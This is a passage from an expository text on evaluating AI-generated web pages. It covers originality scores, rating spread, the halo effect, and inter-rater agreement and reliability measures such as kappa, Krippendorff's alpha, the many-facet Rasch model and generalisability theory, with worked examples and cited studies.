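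Zhu and colleagues applied the same calculation to other people's rankings. Mean tau was 0.144 for types of sushi, 0.216 for films, and 0.302 for photo-style images generated by four leading image models. Designers thus agreed on generated graphic design about as much as the public agrees on sushi and films.

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether the designers split into factions with opposing tastes. They looked for cycles, in which one majority prefers design 1 to design 2, another prefers 2 to 3, and a third majority prefers 3 to 1. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21.1% of prompts, but the observed rates were between 6.2% and 15.0%. The researchers conclude that the designers shared a weak common order of preference, with individual noise, and did not form factions.

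This conclusion is too strong. If three of the five designers share one ranking and the other two share the opposite one, the majority always follows the group of three, so there is never a cycle. Cycles can reveal several incompatible rankings within a panel, but not two opposed camps. How much the designers agreed with each other is better evidence. Each panel had one member who agreed less with everyone else, which looks more like a lone dissenter than a split.

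### Why no single page can show originality

A panel might give fifteen pages a 4 for aesthetics without noticing that they all look alike. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) measured this sameness in *Design Creativity Bench*. They had human designers and 15 models design screens for the same 160 briefs, such as a dashboard for a queue of patients.

A program compares two designs by dividing each page into sections, such as a navigation bar or a table, and matching similar ones. It is trained to ignore changes in wording and spacing but respond to changes in structure. Layout counts for 90% of the similarity score and colour for 10%. Distinctiveness is 1 minus similarity. To test the program, the researchers showed three people two pairs of designs at a time and asked which pair was more alike. The program chose the same pair as the people did in 82.5% of cases with a clear verdict, and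 the people agreed with one another 85.0% of the time.

A model's originality is the average distinctiveness between its designs and those that models from other companies made for the same brief. Across the 15 models it was 0.592, compared with 0.764 between human and model designs. The difference was not due to models failing the briefs, since every model met more than 90% of the criteria on average. Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for the human designs.

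The models' designs also changed little when the subject changed. Each task came as two briefs with the same goal but different products and content. The average distinctiveness between a model's two designs was 0.581, compared with 0.902 for the human pairs. GPT-6 Astra was the most original of the 15 models but changed its designs least between the two briefs, so it seems to have a distinctive style that it reuses.

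The 0.764 figure compares people with models, so it doesn't show how much people's designs differ from one another. It could have been high even if every human designer had produced the same unusual page. The two designs in a human pair may also come from different people, whereas a model's pair always comes from one model. The designers adapted examples from public libraries. The researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI design tools.

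Other evidence does suggest that different tools produce similar designs. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 tasks to five tools and found that the results had similar appearance and layout, though colours varied more. They also cite earlier research showing that human web design has become more uniform since 2007, partly because designers use the same software libraries. Models may therefore have learned some of this uniformity from human designs.

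Originality in this sense depends on the set of artefacts being compared. Suppose model A's lift simulator has a distinctiveness of 0.8 from model B's and 0.6 from model C's. Model A's originality is the average, 0.7. If two more models produce glass towers that differ from model A's by only 0.1 each, model A's originality drops to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.4. Its page hasn't changed, so a rater who sees only that page can't tell which figure is right.

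According to the methodology on its website, Contra's *Human Creativity Benchmark* has raters grade each output's originality from 1 ("generic/derivative") to 5 ("highly original"). Raters can only judge this by comparing the output with work they remember, so someone who has seen a hundred AI-made dashboards may give a 2 where a newcomer gives a 4. Showing every rater the same set of designs first would give them some common basis for comparison.

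A model can also easily get a high originality score by doing the task badly. When Rusia and colleagues added weaker models, Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality, above the human designs, but met only 73.7% of the criteria. An originality score is therefore hard to interpret without a correctness score.

### A page that divides its raters

Suppose one lift simulator, in muted blue and grey, gets a 3 for aesthetics from all 20 raters. Another, in neon pink on black, gets a 5 from ten of them and a 1 from the other ten. Both average 3, but these equal averages are arguably misleading.

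1. People use aesthetic grades to choose between pages.
2. Someone who relies on the average will treat two pages with the same average as equally good choices.
3. The blue page leaves everyone lukewarm, while the neon page delights half the raters and repels the other half.
4. For some choices, this difference makes one of the pages better than the other.
5. For those choices, relying on the average therefore leads people to treat unequal options as equal.

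A buyer could reply that premise 4 doesn't apply to them because they need one page for 1,000 visitors, can't find out in advance who likes what, and care only about total satisfaction. If the visitors have the same tastes as the raters, either page earns a total of 3,000 points. This buyer therefore needs only the average, and details about the spread would distract them.

The reply works if every point is worth the same to the buyer, but often it isn't. If visitors sign up only when they would give a page at least a 4, the neon page gets 500 sign-ups and the blue page gets none. If visitors leave when they would give a page a 1, the neon page loses 500 people and the blue page loses nobody. The pages have the same average score, but the neon page is the better choice in the first case and the blue page is better in the second.

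The reply also depends on everyone having to see the same page. A third page, in pale watercolours, might get a 5 from everyone who hates the neon one and a 1 from everyone who loves it, and so also average 3. A site that let visitors switch between the neon and watercolour designs could get a 5 from all of them, but a buyer who looked only at averages would see three mediocre pages. The switch would help only if the split reflects private taste, and not if the same raters would give different grades next week.

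Pairwise comparison also hides the split between raters. Half prefer the neon page and half prefer the blue one, so each page wins 50% of the time, the same result as if raters couldn't tell the two pages apart.

Even a buyer who needs only the average has reason to ask about the spread if few people rated the page. Any four raters would give the blue page an average of 3, but four raters drawn at random from a large, evenly divided public would give the neon page an average of exactly 3 only 37.5% of the time. One time in eight, all four would give it a 5 or all four a 1. Evaluators can address most of these problems by publishing the number of raters who gave each grade along with the average.

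## Whether raters judge each criterion separately

Model A's page got a 5 for aesthetics and a 2 for correctness, so its raters apparently penalized the open doors even though they liked how the glass tower looked. In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression, or their view of one criterion, influences their grades for other criteria. A rater could give model A a 4 for correctness because the page looks professional, or mark down model B's working lift because its shaft is a dull grey.

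The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, although Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found mentions of it from 1909 and 1915. Thorndike studied army officers' ratings of their men on qualities such as intelligence, physique, leadership and character. He thought the ratings correlated too highly, and too evenly, to describe the men accurately. He concluded that the officers saw each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every rating.

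Evaluators often try to keep criteria separate by telling raters to ignore everything except the one they are scoring. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), for example, annotators rate a site's appearance "independent of whether features function". The descriptions of each score help by specifying how many visual faults are allowed, up to two very minor ones for a 5 and six to eight for a 3. But the description of a 3 also calls the site "usable", which encourages raters to consider function again.

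### Why correlated grades do not prove a halo effect

Grades for aesthetics and correctness may correlate because raters let looks sway them. Accurate grades may also correlate, because a model that is good at design may also be good at programming. Eckes and Jin (2022) describe the traditional distinction between "true" halo, which comes from real links between the qualities, and "illusory" halo, which comes from the rater. Here, "halo effect" means only the illusory kind.

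Real relationships between qualities may affect their ratings less than one would expect. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes, and how strongly the qualities were related varied widely from set to set. These differences had only a small effect on how strongly the ratings correlated. A correlation between grades is therefore a poor guide to how closely the qualities are related, and weak evidence of a halo effect.

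Differences in how harshly raters grade can also make grades on separate criteria correlate. Suppose a harsh rater gives model C's page a 3 for both aesthetics and correctness, and a lenient rater gives it a 5 for both. The aesthetics and correctness grades then rise and fall together across raters, even if neither rater let one grade influence the other.

Sometimes the rubric itself links the criteria. *WebGen-R1* (2026) includes a prompt for evaluating "functionality and aesthetics" that has a judge model give a single grade for appearance, based partly on whether elements such as search bars are functional. A broken search bar should therefore lower that grade even if the judge shows no halo effect.

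Because of such problems, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. Asking raters whether they judged each criterion separately isn't conclusive either, since people are often unaware that a general impression has influenced them.

### Two pages with the same code

A better test is to change one quality and keep the others fixed. Suppose an evaluator copies model C's page and replaces its style sheet, the file that controls colours, fonts and spacing, with one in mustard and brown, but leaves the code that runs the lift unchanged. Twenty raters, chosen at random, grade the original, and twenty others grade the copy. If raters judge each criterion separately, the new style sheet should change the aesthetics grades but not the correctness grades.

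If average correctness instead falls from 4.0 for the original to 3.5 for the mustard copy, the model's programming ability can't explain the gap, because both pages run the same lift. Harsher grading could explain it only if chance put more of the harsh raters in the group that graded the mustard copy. The gap could still have causes other than a halo effect.

The new colours may have made the floor display unreadable, which would be a real fault in correctness. The evaluator can check by asking people to read the display on both pages.

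Raters may also have checked the ugly mustard copy more thoroughly. Model C's cars sometimes take a longer route than they need to, which is easy to miss. If raters of the mustard copy noticed this more often, their lower grades might be more accurate. So although the experiment can show that looks influenced the correctness grades, we can't tell from it which group graded more accurately.

Equal grades would be reassuring only if people actually found the mustard page uglier. Each rater should see only one version, because someone who tries both will probably notice that the lifts behave identically and give both versions the same grade.

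### Experiments on beauty and usability

Researchers have run similar experiments on everyday products, mostly with usability in place of correctness. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, had 132 engineering students use a simulated cash machine. The students first rated nine screen layouts, all different arrangements of the same objects. Each student then did 11 tasks on a layout they had rated high, medium or low for looks. For half the students, the machine had delays averaging nine seconds per task and some buttons that failed on the first press.

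The researchers analysed 124 students after excluding eight who saw little difference between the best and worst layouts. Ratings of looks and usability correlated at 0.66 before use and 0.71 afterwards. Students with better-looking layouts rated the machine as more usable after using it. The delays and faulty buttons had no statistically significant effect on those ratings, even though they raised the average time per task from 23.5 to 37.5 seconds.

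The students were no faster and made no fewer mistakes with the attractive layouts, which counts against the objection that those layouts may really have been easier to use. Monk and Lelos (2007), in *Changing only the aesthetic features of a product*, avoided this problem more directly by using paint to make attractive and ugly versions of four can openers. Twenty students each tried one version of every model. On average, they rated the attractive versions 3.13 out of 5 for ease of use and the ugly ones 2.53. Among 32 people over 60, the averages were 2.98 and 2.87, which was not a significant difference, but the paint had also made less difference to how attractive they found the can openers.

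In a similar experiment by Sonderegger and Sauer (2010), people rated an attractive phone as more usable than an unattractive one with identical functions. They also completed tasks faster on the attractive phone. If an attractive design helps people work faster, its higher usability rating is partly justified.

Other researchers have found an influence in the opposite direction. In *Is beautiful really usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012), 80 people each looked for items in one of four versions of an online shop, which differed in looks and usability. Looks did not affect the usability ratings, but poor usability lowered the ratings of beauty after use. One of the researchers explains in a summary, *Is beautiful usable?* (Bargas-Avila, 2012), that the hard-to-use shops frustrated people and put them in a bad mood.

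Two later experiments also varied both qualities but followed people over repeated use. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, Grishin and Gillan (2019) had 117 people use a website for patients on four occasions. In *Visual aesthetics and user experience*, Sauer and Sonderegger (2022) had 110 people operate a coffee machine once a week for seven weeks.

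The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared where the published statistics allow it. This measure is the share of variation that a change accounts for, after excluding what the other factors explain. The values for the cash machine are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Product | Effect of looks on rated usability | Effect of usability on rated looks |
|---|---|---|---|
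| Tractinsky and colleagues | Cash machine | 0.075 | 0.010, not significant |
| Tuch and colleagues | Online shop | None found | Poor usability lowered ratings |
| Grishin and Gillan | Patient website | 0.006, not significant | 0.005, not significant |
| Sauer and Sonderegger | Coffee machine | Below 0.01, not significant | 0.047 |

The results may differ partly because the researchers varied the products' looks by different amounts. In the cash machine experiment, the high group's layouts averaged 8.26 out of 10 for looks and the low group's averaged 2.07. Sauer and Sonderegger avoided very ugly designs, so their experiment was less likely to detect an effect of looks.

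The effect of usability on looks in the coffee machine experiment may also have another explanation. To make the machine harder to use, the researchers reduced the display's contrast and replaced text labels with numbers. One of the two questions about attractiveness asked about the display, and participants may have rated it lower because the changes made it look worse.

Grishin and Gillan's results show that correlations between ratings can be misleading. Changing the website's looks did not significantly affect its usability ratings, and changing its usability did not significantly affect the ratings of its looks. Yet among people using the same version, usability scores and scores on one questionnaire about looks had correlations between 0.26 and 0.55. They suspect that some people give high ratings on every scale and others give low ones.

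A page's looks can influence ratings of its usability, and vice versa, but neither happens reliably, so an evaluator can't correct for the halo effect by subtracting a standard amount from every attractive page's score.

### Correlations after allowing for overall quality

Experiments require specially altered artefacts, but researchers can also analyse ordinary grades. They fit a statistical model that predicts each grade from the work's overall quality and the rater's severity, then examine the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted grades). If a rater's residuals on different criteria rise and fall together, the rater may be showing a halo effect.

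Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this method in an audit of judge models that scored school essays. The statistical model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here Pₖ and Pₖ₋₁ are the probabilities of grade k and the grade below it. θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity and δ the difficulty of the criterion. ρ allows for differences between repeat scorings, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving up to grade k from the grade below. The higher grade is more likely for better essays and less likely with harsher judges. Sunkavalli correlated the standardised residuals for every pair of criteria and averaged the results to measure "residual halo".

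Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The planned comparison suggested that judge models showed more halo than trained people. Twelve judges had an average residual halo of 0.264 on Portuguese essays, compared with 0.148 for people grading English essays. The gap of 0.116 just exceeded the planned threshold of 0.10. But the judges and people graded different essays, in different languages and on different criteria.

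Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the same two sets of English essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, and for each set fitted one statistical model to all the grades. This time the human raters showed more halo than the judges.

| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters, fitted with the judges | Human raters, fitted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00–0.07 |
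| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

The last two columns describe the same people's grades for the same kind of work, but the results differ greatly. Sunkavalli concludes that halo values can't be meaningfully compared across studies with different essays, criteria or statistical fits, and considers it unresolved whether judges or people show more halo.

An example suggests why the fit matters so much. Suppose the statistical model, based on a large panel's grades, predicts 3s on both aesthetics and correctness for one lift simulator and 4s on both for another. Carla, one of the raters, gives the first simulator two 4s and the second two 3s. Her residuals are +1 on both criteria for the first and −1 on both for the second, so her residuals on the two criteria rise and fall together.

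Now suppose the researcher fits the model only to grades from Carla and Dan, whose grades are identical. The model now predicts those grades exactly, so all the residuals are zero. Carla's apparent halo has disappeared, although her grades have not changed.

This probably explains much of the difference in the audit. When Sunkavalli fitted the grades of two people and 11 judges together, the judges largely determined each essay's estimated quality. If a person thought an essay was better than the judges did, all of that person's grades for it would tend to be higher than predicted. A real disagreement about the whole essay can therefore look like a halo effect, so the joint comparison may have been unfair to the people.

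Halo also varies when the same raters judge different work. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, measured how stable halo is in a laboratory. The average stability coefficient was only 0.20 when the behaviour being rated changed, and 0.18 when the people being rated changed too. So if a judge model shows little halo when grading essays, that is weak evidence that it will show little when grading web pages.

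### Ways to keep grades separate

One remedy is to have raters score one criterion at a time. Sunkavalli tested this by having six inexpensive judge models score each criterion in a separate request. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In the main tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judge models also score one criterion at a time, partly to avoid halo effects.

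Separate questions stop one grade from directly influencing the next, but the rater still sees the whole artefact, so its looks can influence grades for other criteria. In their third can opener experiment, Monk and Lelos asked 32 older people only about ease of use and never mentioned looks. The attractive versions still scored higher, at 3.08 compared with 2.80, although the effect was significant for only one of the four models.

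Using different raters for different criteria has the same limit, because someone who grades only correctness can still be influenced by how much they admire model A's tower. It does prevent one person's severity from lowering all of a page's grades, which removes one source of correlation between them. But severity can then distort comparisons between criteria. If the correctness raters are unusually harsh, every model will seem better at design than at programming. This doesn't affect the ranking on either criterion, provided that the same people grade every page on it.

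Hiding the visuals goes further, but it suits some criteria better than others. A programmer can grade how hard the code is to maintain without opening the page. For correctness, the script that makes 20 calls on each lift simulator could also record each car's position and whether its doors were open. The rater would then grade that record without knowing what the simulator looked like. Someone would still have to look at the page to check that users can read the floor display and reach the buttons, but they could answer those questions separately.

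When the judge has to see the page, rules of evidence can limit what it infers from appearance. In WebCraftBench, Liu and colleagues tell the judge not to assume from a static screenshot that something fails in use, and they require evidence for every feature that passes. Together, these rules stop the judge from passing or failing a feature on looks alone, but a halo effect is still possible when the evidence is ambiguous.

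An evaluator can test whether any of these remedies works by including a few restyled copies in the real grading and giving each copy to raters who haven't seen the original. If the correctness grades still change with the style sheet even though the lifts are equally easy to operate, the raters need less access to the visuals or stricter rules about evidence.

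## How far raters agree, and how many are needed

Model B's lift simulator got a 5 for correctness, but that grade might have come from one rater or ten, and another rater might have given it a 3. If grades depend heavily on who gives them, the ranking of the models can change when the panel changes. Evaluators therefore need to measure how far raters agree, find out why they disagree and decide how many to use.

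### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of artefacts to which two raters give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of artefacts at random will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if each rater gave out the same number of passes and fails at random. Kappa is therefore the share of the possible improvement over luck that the raters achieved.

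If two raters pass or fail 100 lift simulators and agree on 85 of them, kappa can still vary widely depending on how many of the simulators are good.

| | Mostly good pages | Mixed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 80 | 45 |
| Only the first rater passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both raters fail | 5 | 40 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 78% | 50% |
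| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

On the mostly good pages, the first rater passes 90 and the second passes 85. By chance, both would pass a page with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so they would agree with probability 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. On the mixed pages, the raters pass 55 and 50, so the probability of chance agreement is only 0.50 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Raters who pass nearly everything will often agree even if they can't tell good pages from bad ones, so 85% agreement is weaker evidence of skill when most pages pass.

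Some researchers regard the lower figure as a defect of kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets deliberately have very uneven labels, and instead reports percentage agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two categories, PABAK is twice the percentage agreement minus one, so it is 0.70 for both sets of simulators. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.81 for the mostly good pages and 0.70 for the mixed ones, which reverses kappa's order.

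The right measure of agreement depends on what the grades are for. Of the mostly good pages, 20 got a fail from at least one rater, but only 5 got a fail from both. A developer who wants to find the broken pages can't rely on either rater alone, and the low kappa reflects that. Someone who only wants the overall pass rate would get 90% from one rater and 85% from the other, so kappa makes the raters look less reliable than they are for that purpose. Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

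Kappa is undefined when raters give every answer the same grade, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happened in two experiments in *ragR* (2026), which describes software for assessing systems that answer questions from documents. The two annotators agreed perfectly, rating every answer as fully relevant.

Ordinary kappa also treats a 5 against a 4 as being as serious a disagreement as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. With quadratic weights, a gap of one grade counts 1 and a gap of four counts 16. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reports weighted kappa for pairs of people who graded news summaries from 1 to 7. The pairs gave identical grades for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.50, because most raters gave most summaries a 7. They gave identical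 grades for overall quality much less often, yet weighted kappa was nearly as high, at 0.47.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with categories or numbers, and with missing grades. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers it to kappa and ordinary correlations partly for this flexibility. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same artefact, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two grades in the data. For numerical grades, disagreement usually means the squared difference.

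In the example about taste, Ana graded the three lift simulators 5, 3 and 4 for aesthetics, and Ben graded them 4, 3 and 5. Their squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so Dₒ is 0.67. Across all 15 pairs of the six grades, the average squared difference is 1.6, so alpha is 1 − 0.67 / 1.6 = 0.58. If Ben gave every simulator one grade less, alpha would fall to 0.24, even though his ranking of them would not change.

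The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in numerical grades that comes from differences between artefacts, so it directly estimates reliability. Some forms count differences in rater severity as error and others ignore them. For Ana and the harsher Ben, the correlation is 0.38 if severity counts as error and 0.50 if it does not. There are also separate forms for a single rater's grades and for a panel's average. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used.

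| Measure | Suitable data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any categories, alongside another measure | Includes luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories such as pass and fail | Low or undefined when most artefacts get the same grade |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered grades | Depends on the chosen weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, most kinds of scale, missing grades | Counts severity as disagreement |
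| Intraclass correlation | Numerical grades, especially averages over a panel | Differs between forms |

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three people compared each pair of AI-built interfaces. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works for larger panels, was 0.525. The paper calls this "moderate", a label Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. They based their labels on personal opinion, so it is more informative to compare a kappa with those of other panels that did a similar task.

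### Why raters disagree

Suppose Ana gives model C's page a 4 for correctness and Ben gives it a 2. A measure of agreement shows the gap between their grades but not the reason for it.

Ben may simply be severe, in which case he will also give the other pages lower grades than Ana does.

A rater may grade the same item differently on different occasions, which only repeat grading can reveal. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tests judge models for this by running each one several times on the same items and calculating alpha across the runs. Stored answers can easily spoil such a test. When Anand first repeated gradings by judge models for *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the service that relayed the requests returned exact copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

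Ben may also interpret the rubric differently. The anchor for a 2 is that the cars "ignore some calls", and he may think this includes a car that takes a long way round to a waiting passenger. He will then give low grades to every page with this behaviour and grade the rest normally. Discussion can uncover such differences before the main grading begins. For *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech, three linguists graded the same 50 samples in a pilot. The researchers reviewed the disagreements with them and rewrote the guidelines.

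Finally, Ben and Ana may have different tastes, though this is more likely for aesthetics than for correctness. This difference remains even after they agree on what the rubric means.

### The many-facet Rasch model

An evaluator can estimate severity and correct for it with the many-facet Rasch model, which Sunkavalli used to look for halo effects in essay grades. Without the term for repeat scorings, the equation is

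log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

The left-hand side is the log odds of grade k against the grade just below it. Here θ is quality, α is the rater's severity, δ is the criterion's difficulty, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to grade k.

Suppose model C's page has a quality of 2, correctness has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater of average severity, α is 0, so the log-odds are 2 − 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The odds are then about 2.7 to 1, so when this rater gives the page a 3 or a 4, the grade is a 4 about 73% of the time. For a harsher rater with an α of 1, the log-odds are 0, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. The harsher rater therefore tends to give the same page a lower grade.

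Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a program estimates them together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of grades. This works only if the raters' work overlaps. If Ana graded only model A's pages and Ben graded only model B's, low grades from Ben could mean that he is harsh or that model B is bad, and no calculation could separate the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough shared work to link all the raters.

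The step difficulties show whether the scale works. They should rise with the grade, because moving from 4 to 5 should take a better page than moving from 3 to 4. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps were badly out of order. Yet alpha for the question on violence was 0.758, so raters can agree well on a scale whose grades don't work as intended. One remedy is to merge neighbouring grades.

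Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a model that gives each rater a separate set of steps, so it can detect raters who stick to the middle of the scale unless the work is very good or very bad. They applied it to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained people had graded the summaries on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly different versions of language models.

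T5 had the highest average grade of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Many of the grades for one of these two models had come from harsh raters, one of whom also avoided the ends of the scale.

The new order is tentative, though. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source's summaries separately because they could not estimate one model for all the sources together. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so part of the change in order may come from fitting the sources separately. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

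A single severity score for each rater can also hide differences in how raters read the rubric. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for every pairing of a language model and a question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The language models tended to interpret the most extreme questions more literally than people did, but applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly. In a study of lift simulators, a term for each pairing of a rater and a criterion could show that Ben is harsh about correctness but not about aesthetics.

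The basic model also leaves out changes over time, such as a rater becoming harsher during a long afternoon. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even many of the more flexible versions leave out any effect on severity of the order in which raters see the work.

Some disagreement remains after any such correction. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the severity model to eight people's grades for 1,600 summaries and measured how far the actual grades were from the predicted ones. More disagreement remained on coherence, where the gap was larger than the overall median in 57.3% of cases, than on relevance, where it was larger in 43.0%.

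### Generalisability theory

The Rasch model corrects individual grades, while generalisability theory estimates how reliable a whole grading plan is and how reliable it would be with more raters or prompts. Classical test theory has a single error term, which generalisability theory splits by cause (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

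Suppose several models each build one page for each of p prompts, and r raters grade every page. If V stands for variance, the reliability of the models' average grades is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/p + V(model × rater)/r + V(rest)/(p × r)]

V(model) reflects the real differences between models. V(model × prompt) reflects models doing better on some prompts than on others. With only one build per prompt, it also includes luck in the build. V(model × rater) reflects raters favouring particular models, for example if Ana likes model A's house style. V(rest) covers everything else, including inconsistency. General severity is left out because it doesn't affect the models' order.

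For example, let the four variances be 4, 6, 1 and 9.

| Prompts | Raters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.82 |

Adding prompts reduces every source of error except V(model × rater), which only adding raters can reduce. With a single rater, reliability cannot exceed V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × rater)], which is 4/5 here. Two raters with 30 prompts give higher reliability than one rater with any number of prompts.

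Anand measured this ceiling with judge models that graded answers from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 language models, each with three sets of instructions). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for a pool of nine judges and rose to 0.80 after Anand removed a weak judge, an old one and a duplicate. A reliability figure for a single judge therefore means little without a description of the pool it comes from.

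Anand also tried MT-Bench's own grading instructions, which use a scale of 1 to 10 and supply some reference answers. On a matched set of systems, questions and judges, two judges with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75, and one judge needed 77 questions to match that. The ceiling for one judge was 0.798, so adding more questions could not have raised reliability to 0.80. When judges instead chose between each answer and a fixed comparison answer, the ceiling rose to 0.986. That test covered only 11 systems, but it suggests that the low ceilings come mainly from absolute ratings on a general rubric.

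The same limit applies to people. Anand reports that, for one criterion in an older study of summaries, the variance from raters favouring particular systems was 0.34 times the variance between systems when the raters were experts, and 0.67 times when they were crowd workers. By the formula above, the ceiling would be about 0.75 for a single expert and 0.60 for a single crowd worker.

Reliability also depends on how much the compared models differ. On questions that Anand had selected for separating systems well, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variation in grades. Among ten leading models, the share was 1.9%. A panel that reliably separates strong models from weak ones may therefore be unable to rank the top five.

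A more reliable panel is not necessarily much more accurate. On the older summaries, increasing the panel from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, so the added judges and articles mostly made the panel's own ranking more repeatable.

To plan a study, an evaluator can run a small pilot, estimate the variances and try different numbers in the formula. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends such pilots for judge models, because a fixed budget can pay for more items, more prompt wordings or more repeats. For web pages, including repeat builds would also be sensible.

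### How many raters a page needs

A simpler formula is enough for an evaluator who wants a reliable grade for each page and plans to average several raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters as

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where r is the reliability of one rater's grades. If r is 0.4, six raters reach 2.4 / 3 = 0.80.

| Raters | Reliability of the average |
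|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.90 |

The first five extra raters double the reliability, but the next eight raise it by only 0.10. If we take the median correlation of 0.31 between Diederich's readers as r, each essay would need nine readers to reach a reliability of 0.80.

Improving the instructions can cost less than adding raters. If a clearer rubric raised r from 0.4 to 0.6, three raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.80, and six for 0.90.

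The formula works only if raters make independent errors. Six people who grade from the same misleading screenshot will make the same mistake, and averaging will preserve it. Copies of one judge model have the same problem. Anand included one model twice, through two providers, and switching provider produced at most 5% of the variance found between different current models. A panel of six copies would therefore add little independent opinion.

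Counting grades instead of people can also be misleading. If three people each grade the same 100 pages, the study has 300 grades, but they reflect only three people's habits and tastes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that earlier work on sample sizes treated each item's annotations as unrelated to those of other items, although most annotators rate many items. It advises people who build evaluation datasets to consider using more annotators per item.

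Comparing models over many prompts requires fewer raters per page because errors on individual pages partly cancel out. Three raters per page may be enough if the evaluator uses different people for different pages or has checked that no rater favours a particular model.

### Web apps with and without a rubric

WebDevJudge is one of the few studies to measure agreement on generated web apps both with and without a rubric. Li and colleagues began with 10,501 requests from a public voting site, each with two apps and the user's vote. They removed duplicates, unsafe or unclear requests and apps that failed to run, which left 1,713 pairs.

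Two expert annotators then used both apps in each of 100 sampled pairs and decided which was better or whether they were tied. They agreed with each other on 65.0% of pairs and with the original users on 53.0%.

Li and colleagues responded by writing a rubric tree for each request. Each tree has three branches, covering the app's purpose, its visible elements and its interactive behaviour, and each branch divides into yes/no items. They wrote trees by hand for 50 pairs, and two annotators using them agreed on 92.0% of the pairs.

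Writing a tree by hand takes about 20 minutes, even without background research, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. Its trees had about 30 final items on average. A third annotator who used model-written trees for the same 50 pairs mostly reached the same verdicts. The final benchmark has 654 pairs, including 138 ties.

| Comparison | Pairs | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
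| Two annotators, no rubric | 100 | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| Annotators and original users, no rubric | 100 | 53.0% | 77.9% |
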